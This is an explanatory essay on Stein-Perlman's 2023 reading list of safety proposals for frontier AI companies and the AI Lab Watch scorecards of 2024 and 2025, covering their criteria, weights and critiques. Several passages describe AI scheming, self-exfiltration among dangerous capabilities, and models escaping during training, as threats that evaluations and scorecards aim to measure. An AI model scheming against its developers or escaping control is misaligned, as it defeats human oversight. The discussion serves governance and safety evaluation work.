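# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Ideas for AI labs" reading list and the AI Lab Watch scorecard

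## Collecting the proposals: the 2023 reading list and its sources

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Ideas for AI labs* is an annotated reading list of proposals for what the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence should do about safety, security and governance. Stein-Perlman posted it on 24 April 2023 and last updated it on 9 July. In 2024 Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on criteria based on similar recommendations. A rebuilt version followed in 2025, and the site has not been maintained since September 2025.

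A frontier AI company, also called a lab in the literature, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The usual examples in 2023 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such a company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's precautions. Stein-Perlman compiled the list mostly with existential risk in mind, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it hardly covers everyday concerns about AI products, such as bias or copyright.

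At the time, Stein-Perlman worked at AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. The group's review of the year, Stewart and Grace (2022), reported that it had hired Stein-Perlman as a research analyst while growing from two staff to seven. Stein-Perlman announced having left on 31 January 2024 in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes* (2023), a thread of short posts begun the previous November. The list was for researchers in AI strategy. *Framing AI strategy* (2023), which Stein-Perlman published that February, had defined strategy as research that informs interventions towards a goal, and AI strategy as strategy aimed at making AI go better. The list does not explain technical safety work. For example, one entry is that a company should "pay the alignment tax", meaning accept the extra cost of making a model do what its developers intend, but it does not specify which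 methods to fund.

### From general lists to particular ideas

Stein-Perlman begins with general collections of proposals, then separates levers, which are things a company can do, such as publishing a paper or keeping it private, from desiderata, which are things one would want of it, such as slow diffusion of dangerous know-how. The two can be hard to tell apart, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that one source listed under levers, a list of "affordances" in *Framing AI strategy*, may belong under desiderata. The reading list then groups the ideas themselves under coordination, transparency, publication practices, structured access to models, governance structure and miscellanea.

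Several of the general pieces are essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Some of Karnofsky's advice to AI companies is familiar, such as doing safety research, maintaining strong security and limiting hype. The more distinctive advice is to prepare for a time when a company may have to withhold a very profitable model, a decision that could expose an ordinary corporation to a lawsuit and anger employees who own its shares. Karnofsky wants companies to choose a legal structure and directors suited to such a decision, rehearse it, and warn investors and staff in advance. Karnofsky also suggests asking whether commercial interest alone would explain any measure that a company presents as a public benefit, a question that also arises for anyone who grades companies on their conduct.

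Coordination comes first among the ideas, and its main entry is that companies should agree not to train or deploy dangerous AI. Such an agreement needs a shared way of telling which models are dangerous. Stein-Perlman lists *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) under this entry, a paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable catastrophic harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. The paper names nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons, and escaping to run copies of itself elsewhere. It defines "extreme" harm broadly enough that it can start at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars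 of damage, far short of extinction. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The paper recommends that a company respond to worrying results by delaying or pausing training, changing its methods, or settling for a weaker model.

Shevlane and colleagues want three groups to run the tests: the company's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it; outside researchers to whom the company gives access; and independent auditors, whose judgement feeds into the decision to deploy. In 2023 they thought the supply of such auditors was underdeveloped. Gomez, Buick and colleagues report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that by December 2025 many frontier companies had built outside evaluations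 into their release process. METR tested models for dangerous capabilities, Irregular for skill at cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working against their safety measures to gain power.

Stein-Perlman values transparency because it makes coordination and some regulation possible. Much of this group concerns auditing, including a proposal by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett 2023) describes such a function as a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board of directors. Schuett takes the idea from ordinary corporate practice, in which the people who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks, specialists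 in fields such as compliance and security support and challenge them, and internal auditors assure the board that the whole arrangement works. Such a team could find precautions that exist only on paper, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. It also slows work down, depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices, and fails its purpose if senior management captures it.

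The proposal fits a little awkwardly under transparency, since an internal auditor reports to directors and not to the public. It has also been adopted less widely than outside testing of models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that any assurance work at frontier companies covered company-wide governance or compliance with the company's own safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but lets them decide who provides it.

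Stein-Perlman says labs should "minimize/delay the diffusion of their capabilities research", meaning research that makes models more powerful. In *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts*, Cottier (2022) concluded that publishing algorithmic details and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for a training run, does more to spread the technology than publishing code, datasets or trained models. If that is right, a company can keep its model weights secret and still give rivals more useful information in a paper's methods section. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's work. Stein-Perlman lists the demands for secrecy and outside checking together without discussing how to trade one off against the other.

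Structured access eases the conflict somewhat. A company lets outsiders use a model through an interface it controls, without giving them the weights. Researchers can probe the model while the company monitors its use and cuts off anyone who abuses it. But this limits safety testing because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, a company's own researchers can look deeper into a model than such an interface allows. The next group, governance structure, is the thinnest. It has two entries, one on designing an ethics board and one by Karnofsky that Stein-Perlman describes as containing "relevant discussion but not really recommendations".

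Much of the substance is in the miscellaneous entries, which cover safety research, security, planning, incident reports, and attempts to improve what rival labs and governments do. One entry recommends bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report unknown vulnerabilities or, for AI, dangerous capabilities. OpenAI already had a bounty programme.

Another proposal, the windfall clause, has the most exact terms. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that AI companies, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, bind themselves to give away part of any they earn. The rate rises in brackets, like an income tax, based on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%,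 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in a year when world product is $268 trillion. It pays 1% of the $2.41 trillion in the first taxed bracket, about $24 billion, and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the next, $464 billion, for a total of about $488 billion.

Profits on that scale are improbable for any one company, so the expected cost of signing is low. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that a tax on such profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual firms and could pay out across borders. Their answer to evasion is weaker, since careful drafting will not stop a company determined to break its word. The clause is also a loose fit for a list about existential risk, because it concerns who shares in the gains from AI and bears only indirectly on whether AI causes a catastrophe.

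### The survey at the head of the list

Stein-Perlman calls *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, "the best collection of ideas for labs". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the survey's "AGI labs" are mostly the same firms as the frontier AI companies. The paper's survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, so Stein-Perlman must have added it after first posting the list.

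Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from labs, academia, think tanks and other organisations to take a survey, and 51 responded, 25 of them from labs. Respondents rated 50 statements (30 compulsory, 20 optional) about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The mean rating across all statements was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one.

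| Practice | Mean | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.80 | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| Commission outside teams to attack the model | 1.76 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% | 9.8% |
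| Notify parties whom the model will harm | 0.89 | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 0.72 | 59.0% | 15.4% |
| Avoid deploying models far ahead of all others | 0.64 | 56.8% | 16.2% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 13.2% |

The top-ranked practices are ones a company can carry out or commission on its own terms. Support is weaker for practices that require a company to tell rivals or governments about a coming release, let competitors examine it, or hold a model back because it is too far ahead. This is awkward for a reading list whose ideas start with coordination. An important exception is that 96% agreed labs should report accidents and near misses to state actors and to one another. Internal audit scored 1.29 and access for independent researchers 1.22, so both had clear support but were not favourites. Schuett and colleagues did not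 ask about the windfall clause.

Lab staff agreed more, on average, than any other group, with a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues report both gaps as statistically significant, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats each rating as a separate observation, even though each person gave dozens of them. They found no significant differences on individual statements. Still, the raw averages suggest that lab staff were less supportive of some of the more constraining ideas. Lab staff averaged 1.36 on pausing development when sufficiently dangerous capabilities are found, while academics and civil society each averaged 1.91.

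A survey of this kind can show that few of the people asked reject a proposal in principle, but not what they would give up for it. Respondents judged each statement alone, with no price or date attached. They didn't have to say whether an outside audit would be worth a six-month delay, or which of two good practices a company should pay for first. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but regard this as "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of whatever has broad support. This is a fair defence of the survey as a starting point, but a weaker defence of the ranking, which measures how acceptable a practice sounded and is weak evidence of how much it would reduce risk.

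The team picked experts for their record in AGI safety and governance, and admits a likely bias towards people it already knew. The Unjournal commissions reviews of published research, and in its *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator also worries about selection bias, in this case towards safety-minded respondents. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI, though the other 18 stayed anonymous. Some of the statements were also based on what labs already did or had announced, which made them easy for lab staff to agree with.

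Stein-Perlman directs readers to "100 ideas" in the paper. Fifty are the rated statements, and the other fifty are suggestions that respondents wrote in when asked what was missing. Nobody rated the suggestions, so the survey doesn't show whether experts agree on them. Each came from a single respondent, except for two. They range from protection for whistleblowers to caps on model size, and the suggestion that labs should generate realistic models of catastrophic risk appears twice in slightly different words.

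### How well the list is made

Stein-Perlman admits that the list includes works its compiler had not read. Sources within a group are ordered by a rough mix of relevance to existential risk, quality and influence, but only where Stein-Perlman "bothered" to sort them. A note on watermarking (putting hidden marks in a model or its output) says that Stein-Perlman is not excited about it and does not know whether the source is any good. Comments like these are useful, and the list should have had more of them. In the companion list on public policy, *AI policy ideas*, Stein-Perlman tells readers to study roughly the first five entries carefully and strikes through the sources likely to be less useful.

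Some entries don't help outsiders, because they point to an unpublished paper, a private literature review or a private reading list. Others appear more than once. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues is listed three times, which is reasonable for a work that covers several topics but makes the literature look larger than it was. The list also draws on a small group of writers. Schuett wrote or co-wrote at least six of the works, the survey and the paper about model evaluation share two authors, and Shevlane was one of the survey's respondents. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected writers would be. The copy of *Ideas for AI labs* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, has further entries on technical standards and on OpenAI's long-term plans, though both copies are dated 9 July 2023.

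The list's most serious gap is security. The general section has one report on adapting cybersecurity frameworks to AI, and the miscellanea have a single line on improving labs' security, with a note that the private reading list on the subject contains little about what labs should do. Anyone who steals a model's weights can use it without the developer's restrictions, and most of the other precautions then offer little protection. The survey itself includes more security measures, such as protection against espionage (which scored 1.63), a rule that at least two people must approve critical decisions, and a system for tracking every copy of the weights.

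A company that wanted to act on the list would also struggle to know where to begin. "Report incidents" and preventing new leading labs from appearing are both listed among the miscellanea, although the first is a modest administrative task and the second is an ambition for the whole industry. Few entries come with a cost, a deadline or a rank. Rough comparisons are possible, and a strategist could use them. Gomez and colleagues, writing two and a half years later about internal audits alone, rate audits of the models themselves high in cost and in the friction they add to a release, and expect their findings to go stale quickly as models and attacks change. They rate governance audits low on all three.

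The one substantive exchange under the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, was about the list's length. On 25 April 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that busy people are much more likely to read three or four texts of at most 2,000 words each, about 40 minutes of reading in total, than a comprehensive list. Stein-Perlman replied half an hour later that a short list would be good too but would fill a different niche. His list was for AI strategy researchers and wasn't meant to be read from cover to cover. This reply addresses Miller's point about readership but not how the proposals should be ordered, and even a specialist with a week to read would benefit from knowing which ten matter most.

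Stein-Perlman was by then working on a project that would require such choices. In its newsletter for April to June, AI Impacts (2023) announced the two reading lists and reported, under ongoing projects, that Stein-Perlman was exploring ways to evaluate AI labs on how safely they develop and deploy AI.

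## Turning proposals into criteria: the 2024 scorecard

Stein-Perlman's project on evaluating AI companies became a public website on 30 April 2024, three months after the announcement about leaving AI Impacts. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) describes collecting actions that frontier AI companies could take to improve safety, then evaluating some of the companies on them. The site was a beta version without funding or institutional backing. Friends gave advice and Michael Keenan did most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman did the rest alone.

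The scorecard's categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, security and internal governance. Two more concerned alignment research. "Alignment program" covered the research a company does and publishes, and "scalable alignment" covered methods meant to keep working as models become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than the other companies.

The scores relied on public information, which was often thin. A week before publishing *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman sent some of the companies a long list of things that outsiders could not find out, and got almost nothing back. One example concerned Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. As far as the public could tell, Anthropic's investors Google and Amazon could override the trust at will. After publication, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and clarified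 some policies, and Stein-Perlman raised the company's score from 45 to 48 without Anthropic having to change its conduct. The scorecard therefore measures disclosure along with safety, and a company that takes a precaution without telling anyone gets the same score as one that doesn't take it.

The scores were also relative. One commenter pointed out that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable, since the method has no passing score.

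### What survived from the reading list

The reading list may have supplied criteria for the scorecard, but this is an inference, because the launch announcement does not mention the list, and the list, last updated almost ten months earlier, does not mention a scorecard. The inference is plausible because the two have the same author, AI Impacts had reported the evaluation project in the same newsletter as the list, and many of the list's proposals match the scorecard's criteria. Stein-Perlman had also considered writing a separate post on desiderata for labs, which would have been a step towards criteria. But by 2024 many people were recommending outside testing and better security, so the overlap alone does not show where any one criterion came from.

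| Proposal on the reading list | Counterpart among the criteria discussed at launch |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | Access for third parties to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Structured access | Releasing the most powerful models privately or through a controlled interface |
| Doing and sharing safety research | The alignment program and scalable alignment categories |
| Better security | The security category |
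| Governance structure | The internal governance category, including whistleblower policies |
| Internal audit | None |
| Support for good public policy | None |
| Agreements between companies | None |
| Windfall clause | None |

Agreements between companies are hard to turn into a criterion because no company can make one alone. If two companies are willing to pause and a third refuses, it is unclear who should lose points. Anyone can check whether a company has signed a windfall clause, but the clause matters little to a scorecard about extreme risks. Stein-Perlman still raised the subject, asking OpenAI about its plans for the cap on investors' profits and Google DeepMind whether it had a mandate to share the benefits of powerful AI.

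Public policy is the more serious omission, and several readers noticed it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wanted the scorecard to give companies points for how they respond to legislation. The center had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. Hendrycks thought companies' responses to legislation probably separated good companies from bad ones better than the existing criteria did. A commenter on *Questions for labs* argued similarly that a company with a better influence on government would be more responsible than one with slightly better internal governance.

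Stein-Perlman at first replied that regulation is messy, and that a company might reasonably support a law in public while working in private to fix its flaws. Stein-Perlman later called this reply misleading and agreed that companies should say more about their lobbying. In a further edit, Stein-Perlman expressed the belief, based on published reports, that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Lobbying is hard to score from public sources because companies do much of it in private, but the same is true of security, and the scorecard had a category for that.

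### One criterion from start to finish

Shevlane and colleagues had proposed that outside researchers and independent auditors test models alongside a company's own staff, and nearly everyone in the 2023 survey supported third-party audits. A scorer needs something more specific, and Stein-Perlman's criterion was that companies give "some third parties" access to their models for dangerous-capability evaluations. This is narrower than the proposal because it leaves out alignment evaluations. *Questions for labs* is narrower still. In it, Stein-Perlman wanted to know about evaluators who have substantial independence and are expert at drawing out what a model can do, and did not count ordinary red-teamers, the outsiders whom companies hire to attack a model and find its faults.

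The day after the launch, a commenter called Larks cited a news report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, access to a model before release, and suggested that the site track this. Stein-Perlman replied that the criterion already covered it, but that DeepMind had shared only a system with its safety training and safety filters on, "so don't give them too much credit". *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from May 2024, gives a slightly different account. DeepMind had shared two models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with outside groups that apparently included the institute. Both models had safety training, but only 1.0 Ultra also had the filters. DeepMind did not let the evaluators fine-tune either model (train it further on their own examples).

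These details matter because a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do. If an evaluator asks for help with a step in making a pathogen and the model refuses, the safety training worked on that question, but the model may still be able to answer it. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, and a user might find a prompt that gets around them. An evaluator who can't do either may wrongly report that the model is harmless.

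DeepMind had a good claim to credit under the criterion's literal wording, since it gave third parties access and they tested for dangerous capabilities, but the claim is much weaker given the criterion's purpose. The wording needed a minimum depth of access, which *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* later set. Evaluators should get at least a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them, with no filters running. DeepMind's arrangement with the institute would not have met this minimum. Good fine-tuning tools earn a bonus. The company should also let evaluators publish their results, and ideally it should use those results in its own risk assessment.

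It is less clear how much a company should have to spend on this. In the comments on *Questions for labs*, one person argued that fine-tuning could be extremely expensive if a company set it up naively, and that companies might not have a cheap method working for a new model until some time after training it. Another doubted this, because companies already run many such experiments for their own safety work and a few thousand examples are often enough for an evaluation. Both accepted that letting outsiders query a model is cheap. As of the May 2024 post, DeepMind's limited sharing was the only recent case of pre-release access on the public record. The criterion therefore distinguished DeepMind from its rivals, and giving DeepMind no points would have hidden a real difference.

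### Promises, precautions and open weights

One entry on the reading list advises companies to work out what is good, commit to it publicly, do it, and demonstrate that they are doing it. Stein-Perlman presents these as parts of one process, but a scorecard has to score each one separately. Commitments are the easiest to find because companies announce them. Hendrycks complained that the training category gave many points for voluntary commitments, which a company can easily break, and said it was odd to give so much credit for lip service.

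Yet Hendrycks relied on commitments too. He was surprised that Microsoft had scored 1% on risk assessment, because it had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and so, he thought, must be checking for the hazards they name. Signing is some evidence that Microsoft was checking, but it doesn't show what the company tested or what result would have stopped a release. Stein-Perlman wanted to ask Microsoft how it measured capabilities and where it set its thresholds, but couldn't reach the company.

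Their sharpest exchange was over OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on superalignment, its programme for aligning AI much more capable than people. On 4 May Hendrycks called this a huge commitment that the scorecard failed to reflect. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of what it had at the start would be 1.25% of its total four years later. Hendrycks replied that OpenAI employees outside the superalignment team were complaining that the team had too much computing power. This is better evidence than the promise because it concerns what the team actually had, but it is hearsay that a scorer can't cite. The team did not last, and another commenter soon asked whether OpenAI's alignment program score should drop to zero.

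Judging companies by their actions instead isn't simple, because the right action can depend on how dangerous a company's models are. The deployment category had a criterion on "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies who its users are before giving them access. A commenter who had reviewed the project before launch objected that such checks weren't worth doing for the models of 2024, which posed little risk. The commenter thought it would be fairer to ask whether a company had a credible plan to introduce the checks once its models became powerful. Stein-Perlman agreed and suggested rewording the criterion so that a company should either run the checks or both show that it is ready to and name a level of risk, not set too high, at which it will start. Stein-Perlman hadn't spent much effort on this because it would not have changed any company's score.

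The new wording is better, but it gives points for a plan, so Hendrycks's complaint about promises applies to it too. A commenter in the same exchange made an exception for security, arguing that companies should have to demonstrate that they protect their weights now. That seems right, because a company can add identity checks when a model becomes dangerous, but it can't recover stolen weights. The reviewer suspected that any scorecard of this kind would require particular precautions somewhat arbitrarily.

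The same category was poorly suited to companies that publish their weights. Hendrycks wrote that it seemed to penalise open release, which was "not clearly bad right now", and that the label should be changed to make this clear if it was the aim. The reviewer at first disagreed, but checked the criteria and concluded that Hendrycks was right. The leading criterion allowed a company to release weights if it had named a risk-assessment result that would make it stop. But other criteria in the category required identity checks and action against users who broke the rules, and a company can't impose either consistently on people who run the model on their own machines. A company could therefore meet the leading criterion and still lose the remaining points.

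Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and found that parts of the site contradicted the exception by saying the criteria required private weights. The reviewer favoured releasing a model such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, provided that the release was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's design. Stein-Perlman went further and wondered whether a company might deserve full points for a risky release made to alert people to the danger. Each exception makes the criteria fairer but also harder to apply. For Meta, the practical question was whether any level of risk or capability would make it stop releasing weights, which Stein-Perlman had asked the company directly.

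### Overlap, security and the choice of risks

Hendrycks also accused the scorecard of "triple counting". In the training category, a company earned points for having someone work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. This work earned twice as many points as red-teaming, although red-teaming is easier to verify. Hendrycks expected the same companies to do well in the scalable alignment and alignment program categories, so having a certain kind of research team would raise a company's score in all three.

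Some overlap between criteria is reasonable, because doing research, publishing it and using it to train a model are different achievements, and a company might deserve credit for each. But Hendrycks noted that the training criterion did not require a company to use the method on the models it releases. If so, companies got points for the same research twice. It was also unclear what counted as alignment research. According to the site, companies other than the leaders published almost none, but Hendrycks counted dozens of Meta papers that Meta described as alignment. He thought these papers were about making models more capable, but saw little difference between them and some of the work that earned other companies credit. Unless a criterion that rewards alignment research defines the term, the scorer's own circle will end up deciding what counts.

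The internal governance criteria raised a similar worry about familiarity. By Hendrycks's reading, about 30% of the points were for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop staff from criticising the company. There were none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, which are common in large corporations, even though Schuett's paper on internal audit was on the reading list. Hendrycks thought that older companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose leaders can't act alone as easily, deserved better scores. Linch, a commenter on the announcement, questioned the emphasis on conduct more generally. None of the criteria under discussion measured incentives, and Linch thought OpenAI and Anthropic might have worse incentives than their rivals even if they behaved better, because their income depends on AI, whereas staff at Google DeepMind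 hold shares in a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

The security scores were the least defensible. On 2 May Hendrycks wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman replied, "I share this impression", but said that objective criteria based on public information could not capture it. The site carried disclaimers about this in several places. Hendrycks offered one concrete sign, that Google relies on physical security keys for logging in, which other companies don't do consistently. He was unsure what a good checklist would contain, and the reading list did not provide one either.

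Stein-Perlman thus doubted the scorecard's own security ranking. Disclaimers help people who read them, but the security score still counted towards a company's total, which is what most people would repeat. It would have been better to leave security out of the total until there was a way to measure it, or to show it as unknown. Companies might have concluded from either choice that security doesn't matter, when it matters more than most of what the site could measure.

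Hendrycks's broadest criticism was that the criteria were "highly fixated on rogue AIs". The site's stated focus was extreme risks, but its risk assessment category seemed to give more weight to scheming than to biological weapons. Hendrycks thought the site should state plainly that it treated loss of control as the main danger. Hendrycks also thought the criteria didn't suit that focus particularly well, because many people who worry about rogue AI think a model could escape during training. Hendrycks would have put half the weight on precautions during training and looked closely at companies' plans for using AI to automate AI research.

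Stein-Perlman called the comment very helpful and mentioned some factual disagreements, but did not answer it point by point. In reply to another reader, Stein-Perlman agreed that a scorecard for a wide audience would have criteria that were better justified, "more widely agreeable, and less focused on x-risk". A scorecard can reasonably focus on one kind of danger, and Stein-Perlman had made the reading list's focus on existential risk clear. The main problem was the label, because a visitor worried about biological weapons would not have known how little of the score concerned those weapons.

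One commenter asked for a way to change the weights, so that someone who cared more about scalable alignment, for example, could see how the ranking changed. Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet of the scores that anyone could copy and edit. Some totals were a point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down. People could use the spreadsheet to change how much each criterion counted, but it didn't include the criteria that Hendrycks and others thought were missing. The criteria lasted about a year, until *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* announced that Stein-Perlman had redone the scorecard from scratch.

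## Weighting and scoring: the 2025 rebuild

Six months after launching the first scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2024) published *What AI companies should do*, which addresses a question the reading list had left open, which few things matter most. The post is dated 21 October 2024 and has ten headings. In 2023, Stein-Perlman had praised the survey by Schuett and colleagues as the best collection of ideas for labs. The post mentions that survey, by then seventeen months old, near the end as "an old list".

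Unlike the survey's statements, several of the new recommendations come with a trigger, usually a level of AI capability by which a company should be ready. The recommendations cover only what a responsible company should do on its own, even if rivals don't follow. Stein-Perlman thought less responsible companies needed a different list, focused on transparency and becoming responsible. He calls the post unfinished and mostly doesn't argue for its recommendations, some of which amount to doing good work in a given area.

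### The October 2024 priorities

The most detailed recommendation is on security. Stein-Perlman defines extreme security as protection that would hold against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. This is expensive and was not yet necessary in 2024, so Stein-Perlman recommends being ready to adopt it. A company should be able to switch within about three months, before AI can greatly speed up AI research, which Stein-Perlman thought could happen as early as 2027. The burden must also be tolerable, and the post's example is $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run, and a 75% slowdown in research. Companies should start with physical work such as building or refitting data centres, because AI will later be able to help with much of the rest.

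The recommendation covers model weights and code but not necessarily research secrets, because staff who had to guard those closely could hardly talk to anyone outside the company, and their thinking might suffer. A commenter objected that a single discovery might make training a million times more efficient, which would make that secret more dangerous than any set of weights. Cottier's conclusion that published methods spread the technology more than published models do also supports including research secrets.

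To limit misuse, Stein-Perlman wants companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, give outside evaluators good access, and keep users away from any dangerous capabilities found. Stein-Perlman also wants outside review of deployment decisions by the time AI can triple the pace of research and development. The company would show external auditors its risk assessment and plans, and the auditors would publish a summary with their own estimate of the overall risk. Stein-Perlman was less confident about these two recommendations than about the rest, because misuse might have some good indirect effects and outside review might achieve little if only one company submits to it.

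Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic had already raised practical objections to outside review in reply to *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of about twenty requests that Stein-Perlman posted earlier in 2024. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that auditors and audit standards for AI safety did not exist yet, and that a company would have to choose among organisations that wanted the job, trust them not to leak their access to the model, and decide who could publish what. More generally, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that telling a company to do more of something isn't much use, because Anthropic had usually considered it and chosen what it thought was the best trade-off. Outsiders can't check that claim, as several people in the thread complained. The October post asks for full review only at a future level of capability, which leaves time for an auditing profession to develop.

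The most ambitious recommendation is that companies plan for AGI, meaning AI good enough to replace top human scientists. The best plan Stein-Perlman had heard, largely from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is to build AIs that people can trust to make the hardest decisions, and to do so before anyone builds AI far more capable than people. Stein-Perlman would allow five to ten years for this, during which the US government would have to stop everyone else from going further. No company can carry out such a plan alone, but each can prepare one and publish the outline.

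The post also asks companies to prepare for models that scheme, especially when staff use them internally, and to do safety research and share it with rivals. The remaining, shorter headings cover informing policymakers, letting staff speak about risks, speaking candidly in public about worst cases, and deciding in advance how to respond to warning signs.

### Seven categories

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, designed the site so that visitors could click a row, column or cell to read the evidence behind it. These are the scores on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025, in per cent.

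| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
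| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **100** | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Five of the seven categories correspond closely to headings in the October post: scheming, safety research, misuse, security and planning. Risk assessment, which the post treats mostly as part of preventing misuse, became its own category and has the largest weight. Outside review of deployment decisions has no category. Neither does policy engagement, although readers in 2024 had named companies' lobbying as the first scorecard's main omission. Internal governance, a category in 2024, was also dropped, after the October post had moved it to a footnote listing less important or more speculative actions.

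The new categories address one complaint about the old scorecard, that it focused on rogue AI without telling visitors. Visitors can now see that scheming counts for 21% and misuse for 12%. But the rebuild drops the October post's distinction between responsible companies and others. It scores DeepSeek and Anthropic on the same seven categories, though Stein-Perlman had written that a less responsible company should work on transparency first.

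### How the total comes about

A company's overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic it is

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.5,

or 27.47 before rounding, which the site shows as 27%. The same sum gives 21.0 for DeepMind and 17.4 for OpenAI. It reproduces every total in the table except DeepSeek's, which comes to 1.5 and appears as 1, probably because the category scores are themselves rounded.

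Risk assessment and safety research contribute 21.4 of Anthropic's 27.5 points. Scheming, misuse and security together carry more weight (45% against 41%) but contribute only 2.4 points. Anthropic leads because it tests its models and publishes research, but it has hardly any points for preparing against the dangers it tests for and studies.

Stein-Perlman set the weights by how important a category currently is for safety and by how much "signal" its criteria provide, meaning roughly how well they reflect real differences between companies. This probably explains why security and misuse both have 12%. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from August 2025, Stein-Perlman calls security and the prevention of misalignment more important than misuse prevention and much harder. But outsiders can see little of a company's security, so a score for it carries less information.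 Giving less weight to a category that can't be measured is sensible in a ranking, but it makes a serious danger count for less when companies disclose little about it, so the total can't be read as the share of the work a company has done.

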